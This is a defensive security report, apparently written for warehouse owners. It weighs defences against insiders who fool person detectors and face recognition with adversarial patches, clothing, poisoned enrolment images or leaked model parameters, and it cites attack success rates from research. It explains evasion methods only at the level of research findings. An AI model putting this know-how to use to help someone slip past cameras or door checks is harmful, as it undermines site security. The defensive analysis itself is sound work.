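A site with too many rejected alerts to review them all can have a guard check a random sample. If the guard checks a share *r* of them and the model has wrongly rejected *k* real alerts, the chance of finding at least one of those is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*. With a 10% sample, the chance is about 52% for 7 wrong rejections and 90% for 22. Sampling can therefore reveal a repeated problem, but it will usually miss a single intrusion. Rejected alerts from hours when the site is closed are probably few enough to check in full.

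Finally, the assessor should compare the model's output with that of a separate detector and check how the vendor has connected the two. When the model only reviews the detector's alerts, it can remove false alarms but can't recover a person the detector missed. The mine's system has this limitation because a detector first discards any frame in which it finds nobody. If a detector detects 95% of intruders and the model confirms 90% of those, the guard hears about 85.5% of all intruders, compared with 95% using the detector alone.

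If both examine the video and either can raise an alert, the figure would be 99.5%, assuming that each catches the same share as before and that their errors are independent. The guard would also get the false alarms from both. Assuming independence is optimistic because the two share a camera and perhaps a public base model, and Liang and colleagues didn't test whether a patch made for one model also fools another. Running the model continuously on every camera may cost too much, but the warehouse could run it on the staff entrance and the car park at night, and send the guard any cases where the two disagree.

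## Choosing technical defences that hold when insiders know them

A technical defence against insiders has to keep working after they learn how it works. The developer who wrote it knows the design, the administrator may have a copy on the site's server, and both will remember it when they leave. For more than a century, cryptographers have assumed that the enemy knows everything about a system except a secret key, because a key is easy to replace. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to object detectors in self-driving cars, assuming the attacker knows everything except the random numbers the defence draws while it runs.

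Most defences for vision models have no such key. The vendor can replace a leaked model, as the next section explains, but that won't help if a defence works only because attackers haven't heard of it. The assessor therefore needs to know how each defence performed against someone who understood it.

### Why adaptive tests matter

In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and tailors the attack to it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attack must come after the designers have finished the defence. If a vendor later changes the defence, the new version needs its own test.

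*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls tests with non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". Researchers tuned the existing attacks against older defences, so those attacks may fail against a new one for reasons unrelated to security. Some defences, for example, distort the gradient that an attacker uses to compute a pattern that fools the model. The calculation then fails, but such patterns still exist, and an attacker with a better method may find them.

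Even an adaptive test can be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences whose designers had tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy would have defeated all 13, and the team concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated. A vendor who reports an adaptive test should therefore be able to say who designed the attacks and whether anyone outside the company tried to defeat the defence.

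*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* suggests scoring a defence by the best attack on each image. Suppose two attacks each hide 30 people out of 100, but a different 30. Scored against each attack separately, the defence protects 70 people. But an insider who can try both attacks on a copy of the model will use whichever works on each person and hide 60. Scoring by the best attack on each image would therefore give the defence 40 out of 100.

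### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the detector. At each step, the training software computes an attack on the current detector, adds it to the training images, and adjusts the parameters so that the detector still gives the right answer. The finished detector runs as fast as before and has no separate component that an administrator could switch off. An insider can still copy its parameters and use them to compute new attacks, so an adaptive test has to do the same.

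In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a Faster R-CNN detector on images that combined small patches on objects with very faint changes across the whole picture. They attacked it digitally, with full knowledge of the detector. The table shows average precision for finding people, where 100% is a perfect score.

| Training | Ordinary photographs | Patch on the person | Patterned clothing | Camouflage-style clothing |
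|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96% | 37% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Faint changes only | 96% | 56% | 31% | 40% |
| Patches and faint changes | 95% | 78% | 60% | 56% |

The combined training lowered the score on ordinary photographs by less than one point. Training on patches alone was almost useless, with scores of 35% against a patch and less than 2% against either kind of clothing. A vendor's statement that it trained a product on adversarial patches is therefore weak evidence of protection, and the assessor should ask what else the training included.

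The gains also depended on the detector. On a second detector, the score against a patch rose only from 54% to 58%. On a third, it rose from 2% to 56%, but the score against patterned clothing reached only 17%.

Li and colleagues offer little physical evidence. They ran the trained detector on four videos of people in adversarial clothing, and it found the wearers in most frames, whereas the standard detector often missed them. They argue that digital tests are sufficient because printing and changing light weaken a pattern. This is reasonable for a detector with no added parts, but a benchmark described below found that some other defences also work less well on real footage.

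Retraining doesn't fully protect a detector from new adversarial patches either. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* repeatedly trained a YOLO detector on patches and then made new patches against the result. Detectors that had been through more rounds did better, but they recovered only part of their normal performance against the next round of patches. An insider who leaves with the latest parameters could make that next round.

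For face recognition, the main problem is that protection against one accessory often doesn't extend to another. *FACESEC* retrained its five closed-set networks with a method that places adversarial rectangles on the face during training. The method had been developed on one of these networks, where it greatly improved resistance to patterned eyeglass frames. After retraining, patterned face masks still defeated four of the five networks in more than 70% of attempts.

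The retrained networks were weak against different accessories. One resisted more than 70% of the attacks that used stickers and eyeglass frames but remained very vulnerable to masks. On another, retraining cut the success rate of masks from 100% to 24% but helped much less against frames and stickers. A vendor should therefore report results separately for each accessory. These were digital attacks by people avoiding a match, so the results don't show how often someone could open a door. The warehouse could also take the simpler step of asking people to remove masks and glasses at its staff entrance.

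### Finding and removing suspicious regions

Other defences clean the image before it reaches the detector. A separate program looks for regions that resemble a patch and blurs them or fills them in. A buyer could in principle add such a program without retraining the detector.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, built the first benchmark for comparing these defences. They used 13 attack methods against 11 detectors to make 94 kinds of patch, then added the patches digitally to produce 94,000 images. They tested 11 defences, including two of the certified kind discussed later. In the main test, the attacker fully knew the detector but did not account for the defence. The table gives the average precision for finding people across all the detectors for five of the defences.

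| Defence | Mean | Lowest result | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | | |
| NutNet | 77% | 56% | 0.07 seconds |
| PAD | 76% | 41% | About 30 seconds |
| NAPGuard | 76% | 47% | 0.46 seconds |
| SAC | 61% | 21% | 0.04 seconds |
| DIFFender | 56% | 12% | About 12 seconds |

A defence that takes 30 seconds per image is too slow for live video, however accurate it is. A defence's lowest results matter more to an owner than its average results, because an insider who knows the detector can look for the combination that works best against it.

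NAPGuard located the patches most accurately, but NutNet protected the detector best despite being only average at locating them. A vendor's reported patch detection rate is therefore a poor guide to how many people the camera will detect.

Most defences did little against patches that looked like natural pictures, but these patches had done far less damage to begin with. Against patches made with one such method, SAC left the score at 73% and PAD raised it to 83%. Zheng and colleagues attribute the problem to the limited range of patches the defences had learned from. When they retrained three defences on their larger collection, the scores rose by an average of 15 points. Against one kind of patch missing from the new training data, SAC's score rose from 4% to 71%, but another defence's rose only from 18% to 22%.

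### What happened with printed patches

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 of the patches and photographed them with a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, under five light levels and from many angles. The patches weakened with distance. Without any defence, average precision rose from 60% at close range to 85% at 9 metres. Brighter light also weakened the attacks and helped the defences.

The defences did worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera, scoring 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. A person at the warehouse's staff entrance stands close to the camera and faces it, the two least favourable conditions in the test. The comparison is imperfect because the benchmark measured person detection, not face recognition.

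Defences that did well digitally generally also did well in the physical test, except for PAD, which many of the others overtook because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the image. For a surveillance camera, this is about the worst error a defence can make, because it can hide even an intruder who isn't wearing a pattern. An owner can reduce the danger by running the detector on both the original and the cleaned image and raising an alert if either shows a person, though this requires more computing and may cause more false alarms.

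### How the removal methods fare when the attacker knows them

Adaptive attacks got past many of the benchmark's defences. SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD stayed fairly robust. Zheng and colleagues think PAD resisted because the model inside it is complex, which makes its gradient hard to use. They give a similar explanation for DIFFender, which relies on randomness. Both explanations should worry the assessor, because a defence that only makes the attacker's calculation difficult may fail as soon as someone finds a better method. PAD withstood this particular attack, but that does not show it would withstand a developer with months to prepare.

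Li and colleagues also ran adaptive tests on their own method and ten other defences that clean the image, filter the model's internal signals or detect patches directly. None of the ten kept average precision above 6% against either kind of adversarial clothing. Against a patch, the best of them reached 64%, compared with 78% for the combined training. One image-cleaning defence scored 24%, below the 37% for a detector with no defence, so adding a defence can leave a site worse off against someone who knows about it.

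NAPGuard may work much less well when the attacker knows about it. On the same type of detector, it scored 86% in the benchmark, where the attacker did not account for it, and 47% in Li and colleagues' adaptive test. The two teams used different mixes of patches, so knowledge of the defence may not explain the whole drop. The two teams also disagree about SAC, which still improved detection from 37% to 57% in Li and colleagues' adaptive test. The most likely explanation is that the adaptive attacks differed in strength, as Tramèr and colleagues' findings would suggest.

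### Spectral decomposition and diffusion

Two newer methods also clean the image but look for suspicious regions in different ways. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) split each image into layers of fine and coarse detail. Adversarial patterns tend to have unusually strong detail in several layers, so the software blurs any region where the detail exceeds a set level. It repeats this with different numbers of layers, runs the detector on the original image and each blurred version, and merges the results.

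An attacker who knows the set level can try to stay below it. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined the filter with a detector already trained to resist faint changes. They designed three adaptive attacks, each exploiting the defence differently, and reported the result of the most damaging one. With a patch on the person, the standard detector scored 37%. The filter alone raised this to 59%, the hardened detector alone to 55%, and the two together to 88%. The combination scored 70% against patterned clothing and 55% against camouflage-style clothing.

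The combination barely affected accuracy on ordinary photographs of people, where the score stayed at 96%. On a broader collection of objects, a stricter accuracy measure fell from 37.4% to 34.9%. Processing time rose from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card, which reduces the maximum speed from about 44 frames a second to about 18. A faster version added less than a millisecond but scored 79% against the patch.

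The loss of accuracy may be greater for the detectors that cameras commonly run. Zhang and colleagues also built a hardened YOLO model, but had to replace part of the network because the original version lost too much accuracy. With the filter, the new version scored only 65% on the same ordinary photographs. They don't report a matching score for an unhardened YOLO, so the exact loss is unknown. Still, an owner shouldn't accept figures from one detector as evidence about another.

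In videos of people wearing adversarial clothing, the combination scored 100%. But the makers of the clothing had designed it to fool an undefended detector, so this was not an adaptive test. The hardened detector alone scored at least 99% on the same videos, which suggests the filter was hardly needed there. The work shares several authors and much of its test material with *PBCAT*, so independent testing would make both results more convincing.

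*DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, a type of AI model that generates images, to redraw the entire picture in two passes, each time filling in half of it from the surrounding half. Ordinary regions come out looking much the same, but an adversarial patch usually changes a lot. *DISPATCH* then replaces only the regions of the original image that changed most.

Across three detectors and three kinds of digital attack, the method raised mean average precision from 69% to 89%, with no loss on ordinary images. In a test with a printed patch, one detector missed the wearer in 80% to 100% of frames without the defence and in 17% to 26% with it. On another detector, the miss rate fell from around 40% to between 0% and 9%. The method also helped against patches that create false detections. In 873 photographs of real printed patches, it cut the success rate of untargeted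 attacks from 42% to 25%. This could help a site where an attacker tries to flood the guards with alarms.

Evidence on adaptive attacks is limited. Ma and colleagues tested one detector and added one goal to the attack, making the patch survive the redrawing. The defended detector scored as well as before, but the modified patches were also much worse at fooling the undefended detector, whose score rose from 50% to at least 76%. This shows that surviving the redrawing and fooling the detector conflicted in this attack, but it doesn't rule out a better attack that achieves both.

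The method takes 0.32 seconds per image on a powerful data-centre processor, or about three images a second. Ma and colleagues suggest using it for recorded or nearly live video, which seems right. If something goes missing from the warehouse, an investigator could run the night's footage through the defence and check whether the detector now finds someone it missed. Because the software redraws parts of the scene, the investigator should use its output only to find when the person appears, and keep the original recording as evidence.

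### Guarantees for patches up to a stated size

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that it holds within a stated limit. The owner sets the limit, such as one patch covering no more than 2% of the picture, and the software checks whether any patch within it could change the answer for a given image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) describes the result as a lower bound on performance, whatever the patch looks like and wherever it appears. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), the proof must cover attackers who know the defence completely and have the model's parameters. The proof therefore covers insiders who know the defence, whereas the other families of defence can only be tested against them.

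Many of these defences cover part of the image with a blank mask, run the model, then move the mask and run it again. If the mask positions are close enough together, at least one covers the whole patch, and the model's answer for that version can't depend on the patch. For a mask *m* pixels wide and a patch at most *p* pixels wide, neighbouring positions can be up to *m* − *p* + 1 pixels apart.

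Suppose the image is 400 pixels square, the mask is 80 pixels wide and the owner wants protection against patches up to 40 pixels wide. The mask positions can be 41 pixels apart, so the software needs nine positions in each direction, or 81 runs of the model. Running these one after another at 22.5 milliseconds each would take about 1.8 seconds. Methods such as *CertMask* (2025) are designed to give the same coverage with less computing.

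Some certified defences recover the right answer, while others guarantee only an alert when a patch has changed it. Mu (2024), in *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection*, considers alerts a weakness because a person has to respond. This is a serious problem for a self-driving car, but the warehouse already has a guard to respond to them. The difficulty is that the guarantee doesn't cover every image. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, point out that earlier methods couldn't certify images that the model misclassified, or images whose masked versions produced conflicting answers. Their method extends the guarantee to some of these.

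The guarantee also holds only within the stated limit. *CertMask* leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work, and a car park camera has to deal with both. A patch that covers a few pixels when its wearer is at the far fence covers much more of the image as the wearer approaches, and two intruders can each carry one.

A certified defence can make detection worse when an image contains more patches than the defence assumes. Ma and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker, a certified detector defence that assumes one patch per image, on pictures that mostly contained several. On one detector, mean average precision under a patch attack was 18% with the defence and 51% without it. Zheng and colleagues found almost no drop in performance when they went from one patch to two, but they had set up the test to suit the certified methods, and they warn that the computation required rises exponentially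 with the number of patches.

In the same benchmark test, ObjectSeeker scored about 69% against a single patch, while the uncertified defences NutNet and NAPGuard both scored 87%. This comparison favours the uncertified defences because the attack was not designed to defeat any of the three. A defence with a lower score and a proof may be worth more to an owner worried about the vendor's own developers, if the proof covers the patches those developers could realistically use.

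### Checks across frames

A person doesn't normally vanish from the middle of a car park, so software can treat a sudden disappearance as a warning. Mu's defence compares the detector's output for each frame with its output half a second earlier. If the difference is too large, the software looks for the pixels that caused it, covers them and runs the detector again.

Mu tested the method on 100 dashcam videos, with and without a digital patch. It flagged 95% of the frames with large patches but only 52% of those with small ones. Mean average precision rose from 22% to 36% under attack and fell from 46% to 44% on ordinary video. Speed fell from 63 frames a second to 56 on ordinary video and to 20 under attack. The study is small, has a single author, and did not test adaptive attacks.

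The published error rates imply that the method also flagged about one in five ordinary frames. These false positives do little harm within the defence, because the second step often finds nothing to cover. If a site used the same signal to alert a guard, false alarms would overwhelm the guard.

Another problem with fixed cameras is that Mu assumes the first half-second of video is free of patches, and the method looks for a change after that. An intruder who walks into view already wearing a pattern may never appear in the detector's output, leaving no disappearance to detect. Checks across frames work better against patterns that are effective only at certain angles or distances, because the detector then finds the person in some frames and loses them in others. Given the earlier discussion of persistent errors, an owner shouldn't assume that this will happen often enough.

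AdROD instead generates new variants of the detector for each frame from private random numbers, so an insider who copies the software still doesn't know which variants will examine the next frame. This comes closest to the cryptographer's replaceable key, although one pattern might still fool most of the variants at once. Running ten variants continuously reduced the speed on an in-vehicle computer from 66.9 to 5.4 frames a second. Wu and colleagues offer a faster mode that starts the extra variants only when a tracked object suddenly disappears, but on a fixed camera that mode would have the same blind spot as Mu's method. They designed and tested the system for driving, so its value for surveillance is still unproven.

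### Thermal cameras and other sensors

When a system has a second type of sensor, the attacker has to fool that one too. In the 2026 demonstration described earlier, heat apparently helped the camera detect the patterned car. The advantage shrinks when the attacker knows that both sensors are there. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) reports physical attacks that misled four designs for combining colour and thermal images, including one that ran two independent detectors. This supports Dela Cruz and colleagues' advice to test the two channels together.

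The rule for when the cameras raise an alarm matters as much as the sensors. Suppose a pattern hides its wearer completely from the colour camera while the thermal camera still detects 90% of intruders. If either camera can raise an alarm, the site detects 90% of them. If both must agree, perhaps to reduce false alarms, it detects none. An administrator could switch from the first rule to the second in a few seconds, so the rule needs the same protection as the similarity threshold.

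Sensors that don't use a vision model are harder to fool with a pattern. A light beam across the gate or a contact that reports an open door doesn't depend on what anyone is wearing. These sensors can't identify people, and an insider may know how to avoid or disable them, but knowing the vision model's parameters doesn't help the insider do either.

### Matching the defence to the camera

The warehouse buys its software, so it can't retrain the detector, but it can ask the vendor for a hardened model and for adaptive test results on that exact model. A hardened model is the best starting point for the car park, because hardening adds no delay and protected far better against adversarial clothing than patch removal did. A hardened detector with the spectral filter scored higher against patterned clothing, at 70% compared with 60%, but the filter more than doubles the processing time. A thermal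 camera that can raise an alarm independently would be a sensible addition. The evidence for the staff entrance is weaker, since most of these defences were built for detectors. None of them would stop an administrator from enrolling an accomplice either. The enrolment checks in the next section and a guard who can see people's faces will probably do more there than any patch defence.

The figures below come from different detectors and computers, so they show the rough size of each cost and not an exact ranking.

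| Defence | Accuracy lost on ordinary images | Added delay | Evidence under adaptive testing | Door or wide-area camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on patches and faint changes | Under 1 point on one detector | None | Good, but digital | Wide area: first choice. Door: ask for results for each accessory |
| Spectral filter with a hardened detector | Almost none for people; 2.5 points for general objects | 34 milliseconds | Good, but digital and only from its designers | Wide area: suitable if about 18 frames a second is enough. Door: not tested on face recognition |
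| Patch removal | 0 to 4 points in Li and colleagues' tests | 0.04 to 30 seconds | Mostly weak | Wide area: only if the detector also checks the original image. Door: could remove part of a face |
| Diffusion-based removal | None on average | 0.32 seconds | Limited to one detector and one added goal | Best for reviewing recordings from either |
| Masking with a guarantee | 3 to 8 points for ObjectSeeker | Many runs of the model per image | Proof within the stated limit | Door: a fixed distance makes the limit easier to set. Wide area: poor fit |
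| Comparison with earlier frames | 2 points | 2 milliseconds, or 34 under attack | None | Wide area: may catch someone who disappears partway across. Door: little use |
| Colour and thermal cameras | Depends on the alarm rule | Little if both run in parallel | Purpose-made clothing misled all four designs | Wide area: useful, especially at night. Door: may help to reject a photograph |

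## Controlling enrolment, settings and model files, and noticing misuse

Technical defences don't stop an administrator from enrolling an accomplice, so the owner also has to control who can change the system, and keep records that show when someone has changed it without permission.

### Why access can matter more than skill

In *UniID*, a paper for the 2024 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), Wu, Cheng and colleagues showed that an insider's corrupted enrolment could let other people pass as that insider. They studied this route because ordinary employees usually lack permission to edit the database of enrolled faces. An administrator has that permission and could add the other people directly.

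Recent criminal cases show how much harm a person can do with ordinary access. In February 2025, a company that hosted data for US government agencies fired twin brothers. According to the US Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virginia Man* (2026), the brothers deleted about 96 databases over the next several hours. A jury later convicted one of them of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, among other charges. The Justice Department's *Former contractor admits to hacking employer in retaliation for termination* describes a contractor who lost his job in an IT department in 2021. He got back into the network by impersonating another contractor, then reset about 2,500 passwords.

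Some alleged acts require no computer skill. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *USMS Contractor Arrested for Theft of Government Property* reports the April 2026 arrest of a former contractor at a federal building in Atlanta. He allegedly used his own access card to enter the building and take security equipment, which he planned to install at his homeowners' association's swimming pool.

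These cases show that a working account or card can be enough. None of them involved face recognition, and they can't show how often insiders prefer simple methods, because simple methods leave more evidence for a court. Skill may matter more once a site has restricted what its administrators can do, because an ordinary employee who can't edit the database still stands in front of the enrolment camera.

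### What the enrolment study means for defenders

Of the 52 users whom Wu and colleagues surveyed, 44 (about 85%) said that nobody had supervised their enrolment. Some of them had uploaded a photograph from home, where a lack of supervision is normal, but only 12 people had enrolled solely by uploading. Even if all 12 were unsupervised, so were 32 of the 40 people who had at some point had their picture taken on the spot. The survey was small and asked about face authentication in general, so the figure may not apply to workplace doors. An owner can quickly find out how their own site enrols people.

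Enrolment still needs supervision when software checks for patches. Wu and colleagues tried two existing patch defences on one recognition model, and the attack still succeeded 79% of the time with one accomplice. Both defences were designed for image classification, so one designed for faces might do better. A vendor who offers patch detection to protect enrolment should have test results from enrolment.

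A stricter similarity threshold would not solve the problem either. The strictest setting in the study would have refused nearly 40% of legitimate users, and some attacks still worked. At a warehouse with 200 employees, that would leave almost 80 people waiting for the guard every morning. A site with good cameras and careful enrolment photographs might refuse fewer, but the owner would still inconvenience legitimate users to limit the damage from a few bad reference images. It makes more sense to keep those images out of the database.

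### Enrolment and re-enrolment

NIST's *Personal Identity Verification (PIV) of Federal Employees and Contractors* (2022), the US government's standard for its own staff identity cards, offers a useful model for controlling enrolment. Its chapter *Common Identification, Security, and Privacy Requirements* requires applicants to appear in person at least once or use a supervised remote station. The card issuer or a trusted third party controls the station's equipment, and a trained operator monitors the connection, so a photograph from the applicant's own phone would not qualify. Trained staff check two original identity documents. If enrolment takes several visits, software compares the applicant with biometric data from an earlier visit, which makes it harder for one person to begin the process and another to finish it.

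The warehouse can copy these steps at little cost, though it doesn't need the federal background investigation that accompanies them. Someone from human resources can check the new employee's documents, watch the camera take the picture, and record the date and both people's names.

The supervisor also needs a rule that is easy to apply. Wu and colleagues suspect that a guard without training in information security might not notice a corrupted enrolment while watching it. If the site bans enrolling with anything covering or stuck to the face, the guard doesn't have to judge whether an object is an adversarial patch. An employee with a medical dressing can use a badge and check in with the guard until the dressing comes off. The site should allow religious head coverings that leave the face visible.

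A supervisor checking an enrolment should look at the stored image itself as well as testing that the door opens. In the NDSS study, the system still recognised the insider from the corrupted reference, so a supervisor who only tested the door would have found no fault.

Re-enrolment replaces old references with new ones. NIST lets federal agencies use biometric data for at most 12 years, mainly because recognition errors increase as people age. That limit is too long to protect against tampering, because a corrupted reference could keep working for the whole period. The warehouse should first re-enrol anyone who enrolled without supervision, and could then repeat the process every few years.

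Staff should check identity documents again at re-enrolment. If they rely only on a match with the old reference, and that reference is corrupt, they could enrol an accomplice who also matches it.

### A second factor at the door

A second factor is a separate proof of identity, such as a badge or a PIN. With a badge, the system can compare a person's face with one enrolled face instead of searching the whole gallery. A badge also makes a corrupted enrolment less useful, because each accomplice would need the insider's badge as well as a face that passes.

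An insider who willingly lends an accomplice their badge has to get in without it or wait for its return. If the door system also refuses a badge that has been used to enter but not yet to leave, the two can't easily both be inside on the same badge. This works only if people use the reader on the way out, so a site that lets staff leave through an open loading bay will get many false refusals.

A PIN is weaker against collusion because two people can use it at once. It still helps against a stranger who has found or stolen a badge.

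NIST also allows guards to see the enrolled photograph on a screen as an additional check. This check is cheap and doesn't depend on the recognition model. A guard who sees a face that isn't the visitor's, or a photograph of someone with a sticker on their forehead, has a good reason to stop the visitor.

### Two people for every important change

NIST requires that nobody be able to issue a federal identity card without the cooperation of another authorised person. Earlier guidance on the standard, *Implementation Questions*, explains that the aim is to stop "a single corrupt official" from issuing a card in a false identity or to someone who isn't entitled to one. It quotes a recommendation that different people act as the applicant, the sponsor who requests the card, the registrar who checks identity and the issuer.

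At the warehouse, a manager could request an enrolment, human resources could check the person and take the picture, and the administrator could activate it. Duties should be divided in the same way for replacing a reference image, lowering the similarity threshold, and editing the rule for combining colour and thermal cameras or the instructions for any vision-language model. An edit to that rule or those instructions can suppress alarms.

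The second person approving a change has to be able to judge it. Someone who sees only a request number will probably approve everything. For a reference image, the approval screen should show the old and new pictures side by side. For a threshold, it should show the old and new values with an estimate of how many more strangers would get through the door.

Two-person approval can be slow in an emergency. One solution is to let one person remove someone's access immediately but require two to add a person or relax a setting. Removal needs less checking because a mistake only inconveniences an employee, who can go to the guard, whereas a mistaken addition lets an intruder in.

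The software must enforce the rule, but many products might not. An administrator who can open the database directly can bypass the approval screen. The owner can ask the vendor to block direct edits, or can regularly compare the live references and settings with an approved copy that the administrator can't change.

### Model files and training data

A digital signature lets a device check that a file is exactly the one the vendor released. The vendor computes the signature with a secret key, and the camera or server verifies it with the matching public key before loading the model. If an administrator replaces the model or alters even one parameter, the check fails.

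A signature has several limits. An administrator who can turn off the check can still install anything. An old, weak version of the model also has a valid signature, so the device should refuse to go back to an earlier version without approval. If a developer corrupts the model before the vendor signs it, the corrupted model will have a valid signature. The federal standard also uses signatures on the biometric records in its cards, and a vendor could protect stored face references in the same way.

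Signing a model file does not keep it secret, so the vendor can also encrypt it to limit who can copy the parameters. The device can then load the file, but the local administrator can't read it. The vendor should also restrict the unencrypted copy to the few people who need it and record each time someone opens it.

Organisations should screen people before giving them access. The twin brothers' employer dismissed them when it discovered that one had a felony conviction. Both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to access a government computer without authorisation.

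Tampering with training data is mostly a risk at the vendor. Someone who can add or relabel images could teach the model to ignore a particular kind of person or object, and ordinary accuracy tests might not include the images that would reveal it. The vendor can record who changed which images, have a second person review the changes, and keep a set of test images that the training team can't edit. A buyer should ask whether the vendor has these controls, and whether the product learns from the site's own footage or updates face references after each successful entry. Either feature lets people at the site influence what the product learns, so the owner may want to turn it off.

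### When someone leaves

Access should end at the moment of dismissal. Information Age reports that the company dismissed the brothers on a video call, during which it cut off one brother's network access but left the other's working. The brother who still had access spent the next 56 minutes issuing commands, deleting databases and destroying logs. The Justice Department says the deletions took several hours, but that is still a very short period.

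NIST gives federal agencies up to 18 hours to revoke a card that they can't collect, about 19 times as long as the 56 minutes. But it tells agencies to use emergency procedures when 18 hours is too long, and a system administrator's dismissal seems to qualify.

The warehouse needs a list of everything to cancel: the badge, the face reference, accounts on the camera and door systems, remote access through the vendor, and any shared password the person knew. Some door readers keep their own copies of face references, so deleting a reference from the central database may not be enough. Callers may impersonate a colleague, as the contractor did, so help desk staff should verify a caller's identity through a separate channel before giving out or resetting a password, especially in the days after a dismissal.

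### Replacing a leaked model

Cancelling an account doesn't erase a copy of the model's parameters from someone's laptop. In RAND's report, Zhang and colleagues describe a way to prepare for this called shelved models. The developer divides the training data into several parts and trains a separate model on each. The owner deploys one and stores the others. If there is credible evidence that someone has stolen the deployed model's parameters, the owner replaces it with a spare, so the stolen parameters no longer match the model in use.

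The drawback of spare models is that each model learns from less data. Splitting the data three ways cut accuracy against an attacker with no inside knowledge to 10–12%, from the 18% reported earlier for a single model trained on all the data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that spare models generally do more harm than good, unless the owner has unlimited data or theft is very likely.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how likely theft must be before spare models give better accuracy under attack. Full knowledge cut the single model's accuracy from 18% to 8%, so if the attacker has the parameters with probability *p*, its expected accuracy under attack is 18 − 10*p* percent. This falls to the spare models' 10% to 12% only when *p* reaches 60% to 80%. The estimate favours the spares because it assumes that the owner discovers every theft in time and ignores any loss of accuracy on ordinary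 images. It comes from a small classifier, so the exact break-even point won't apply to a face recognition system.

In *Post-breach Recovery*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022) train every version on all the data instead of splitting it. They add a different set of unrelated, computer-generated images each time, which makes the versions respond slightly differently to attacks. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by less than one percentage point, from 99.5% to 99.3% for a network that recognised 1,283 people.

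Replacing the model was not enough by itself. Attacks made on the leaked version succeeded 97.2% of the time against that version and still worked 86.6% of the time against its replacement. Shan and colleagues therefore added a filter that runs each image through both versions. An attack made on the leaked model usually fits that model better than the new one, while an ordinary photograph fits both about equally well. If *L* measures how badly an image fits the answer the new model gives, the filter flags the image when

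*L*(new model) − *L*(leaked model) ≥ *T*.

The owner sets *T* using ordinary images. When *T* was set so that the filter wrongly flagged 5% of these images, the filter caught at least 99.3% of attacks after one leak. The system could withstand roughly 7 to 10 leaks before more than 20% of attacks succeeded. Attackers who knew about the filter usually reduced that number of leaks by less than one, and by 1.7 in the worst reported case.

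A 5% false alarm rate would be a nuisance at a busy door. If 200 employees each enter twice a day, the filter would flag about 20 ordinary entries daily. At a 1% rate, it would flag about four. The filter still caught at least 98.9% of attacks at that rate after a single leak. Each leaked version adds another model to run, so the time per image rose about sevenfold after seven leaks, from 5 to 35 milliseconds for the smallest images.

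The method is less reliable against insiders because Shan and colleagues assume that the attacker can obtain only a small part of the training data, 10% in their tests, and that no very similar model is available elsewhere. A developer may have all of the data, and if a product is built on a public base model, anyone may be able to download a very similar model. The attacks they tested were also small digital changes to whole images, so there is no evidence yet about printed patterns or person detectors.

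When a face recognition model changes, the owner must also recompute every template, because templates from one model generally don't work with another. That requires keeping the enrolment photographs or photographing everyone again. For most sites, a contract is probably enough if it requires the vendor to report a leak promptly and supply a replacement model, with evidence of how well attacks on the old model work against the new one.

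### Which records can reveal misuse

A single log entry rarely looks suspicious. About two weeks before the dismissals, one of the brothers looked up the password of a member of the public in a government database and gave it to the other. The query may have looked like routine work, and a reviewer would have had to compare it with the brother's assigned tasks to see that he had no reason to run it.

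The same approach works for cameras and doors. The useful signs are disagreements between records that should match, though most have innocent explanations.

| Records to compare | Mismatch | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled faces and staff list | Someone is enrolled who has left or never worked there | Human resources hasn't updated the list |
| Current and approved settings | The threshold is lower than the approved value | An update restored the default |
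| Entries and exits | The same person enters twice without leaving | They went out through a door that someone held open |
| Similarity scores over time | One person scores high on some days and barely passes on others | New glasses, a beard or low sun |
| Door contact and person detector | The door opens but the detector finds nobody | A dirty lens or a camera fault |
| Model file access and update schedule | Someone copies the file when no update is due | A routine backup |

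Similarity scores may help expose a corrupted enrolment. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the accomplices passed the threshold but scored lower than the insider. Nobody has tested whether a site could reliably detect misuse this way. An employee with an old enrolment photograph might produce a similar pattern.

Comparing the door contact with the detector is useful because it works even when nobody knows what caused a mismatch. Repeated mismatches at the same entrance justify checking the footage, whether the cause turns out to be a pattern, a changed setting or a spider's web.

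Administrators must not be able to edit the logs that record their own actions. The Justice Department alleged that, about a minute after deleting one of the databases, one of the brothers asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. If each log entry goes immediately to a separate machine that someone else controls, deleting the local copy doesn't remove the evidence. It is also a warning sign if the local machine suddenly stops sending entries.

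### When most alarms are wrong

Many organisations use software to search such records for signs of an insider threat. But very few employees are offenders, so most alarms will be false even if the error rate is small.

Suppose that 5 of a company's 5,000 staff are misusing the system. An alarm catches 4 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 4,995, which is about 50 people. The share of flagged people who are offenders is

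4 / (4 + 50) ≈ 7%.

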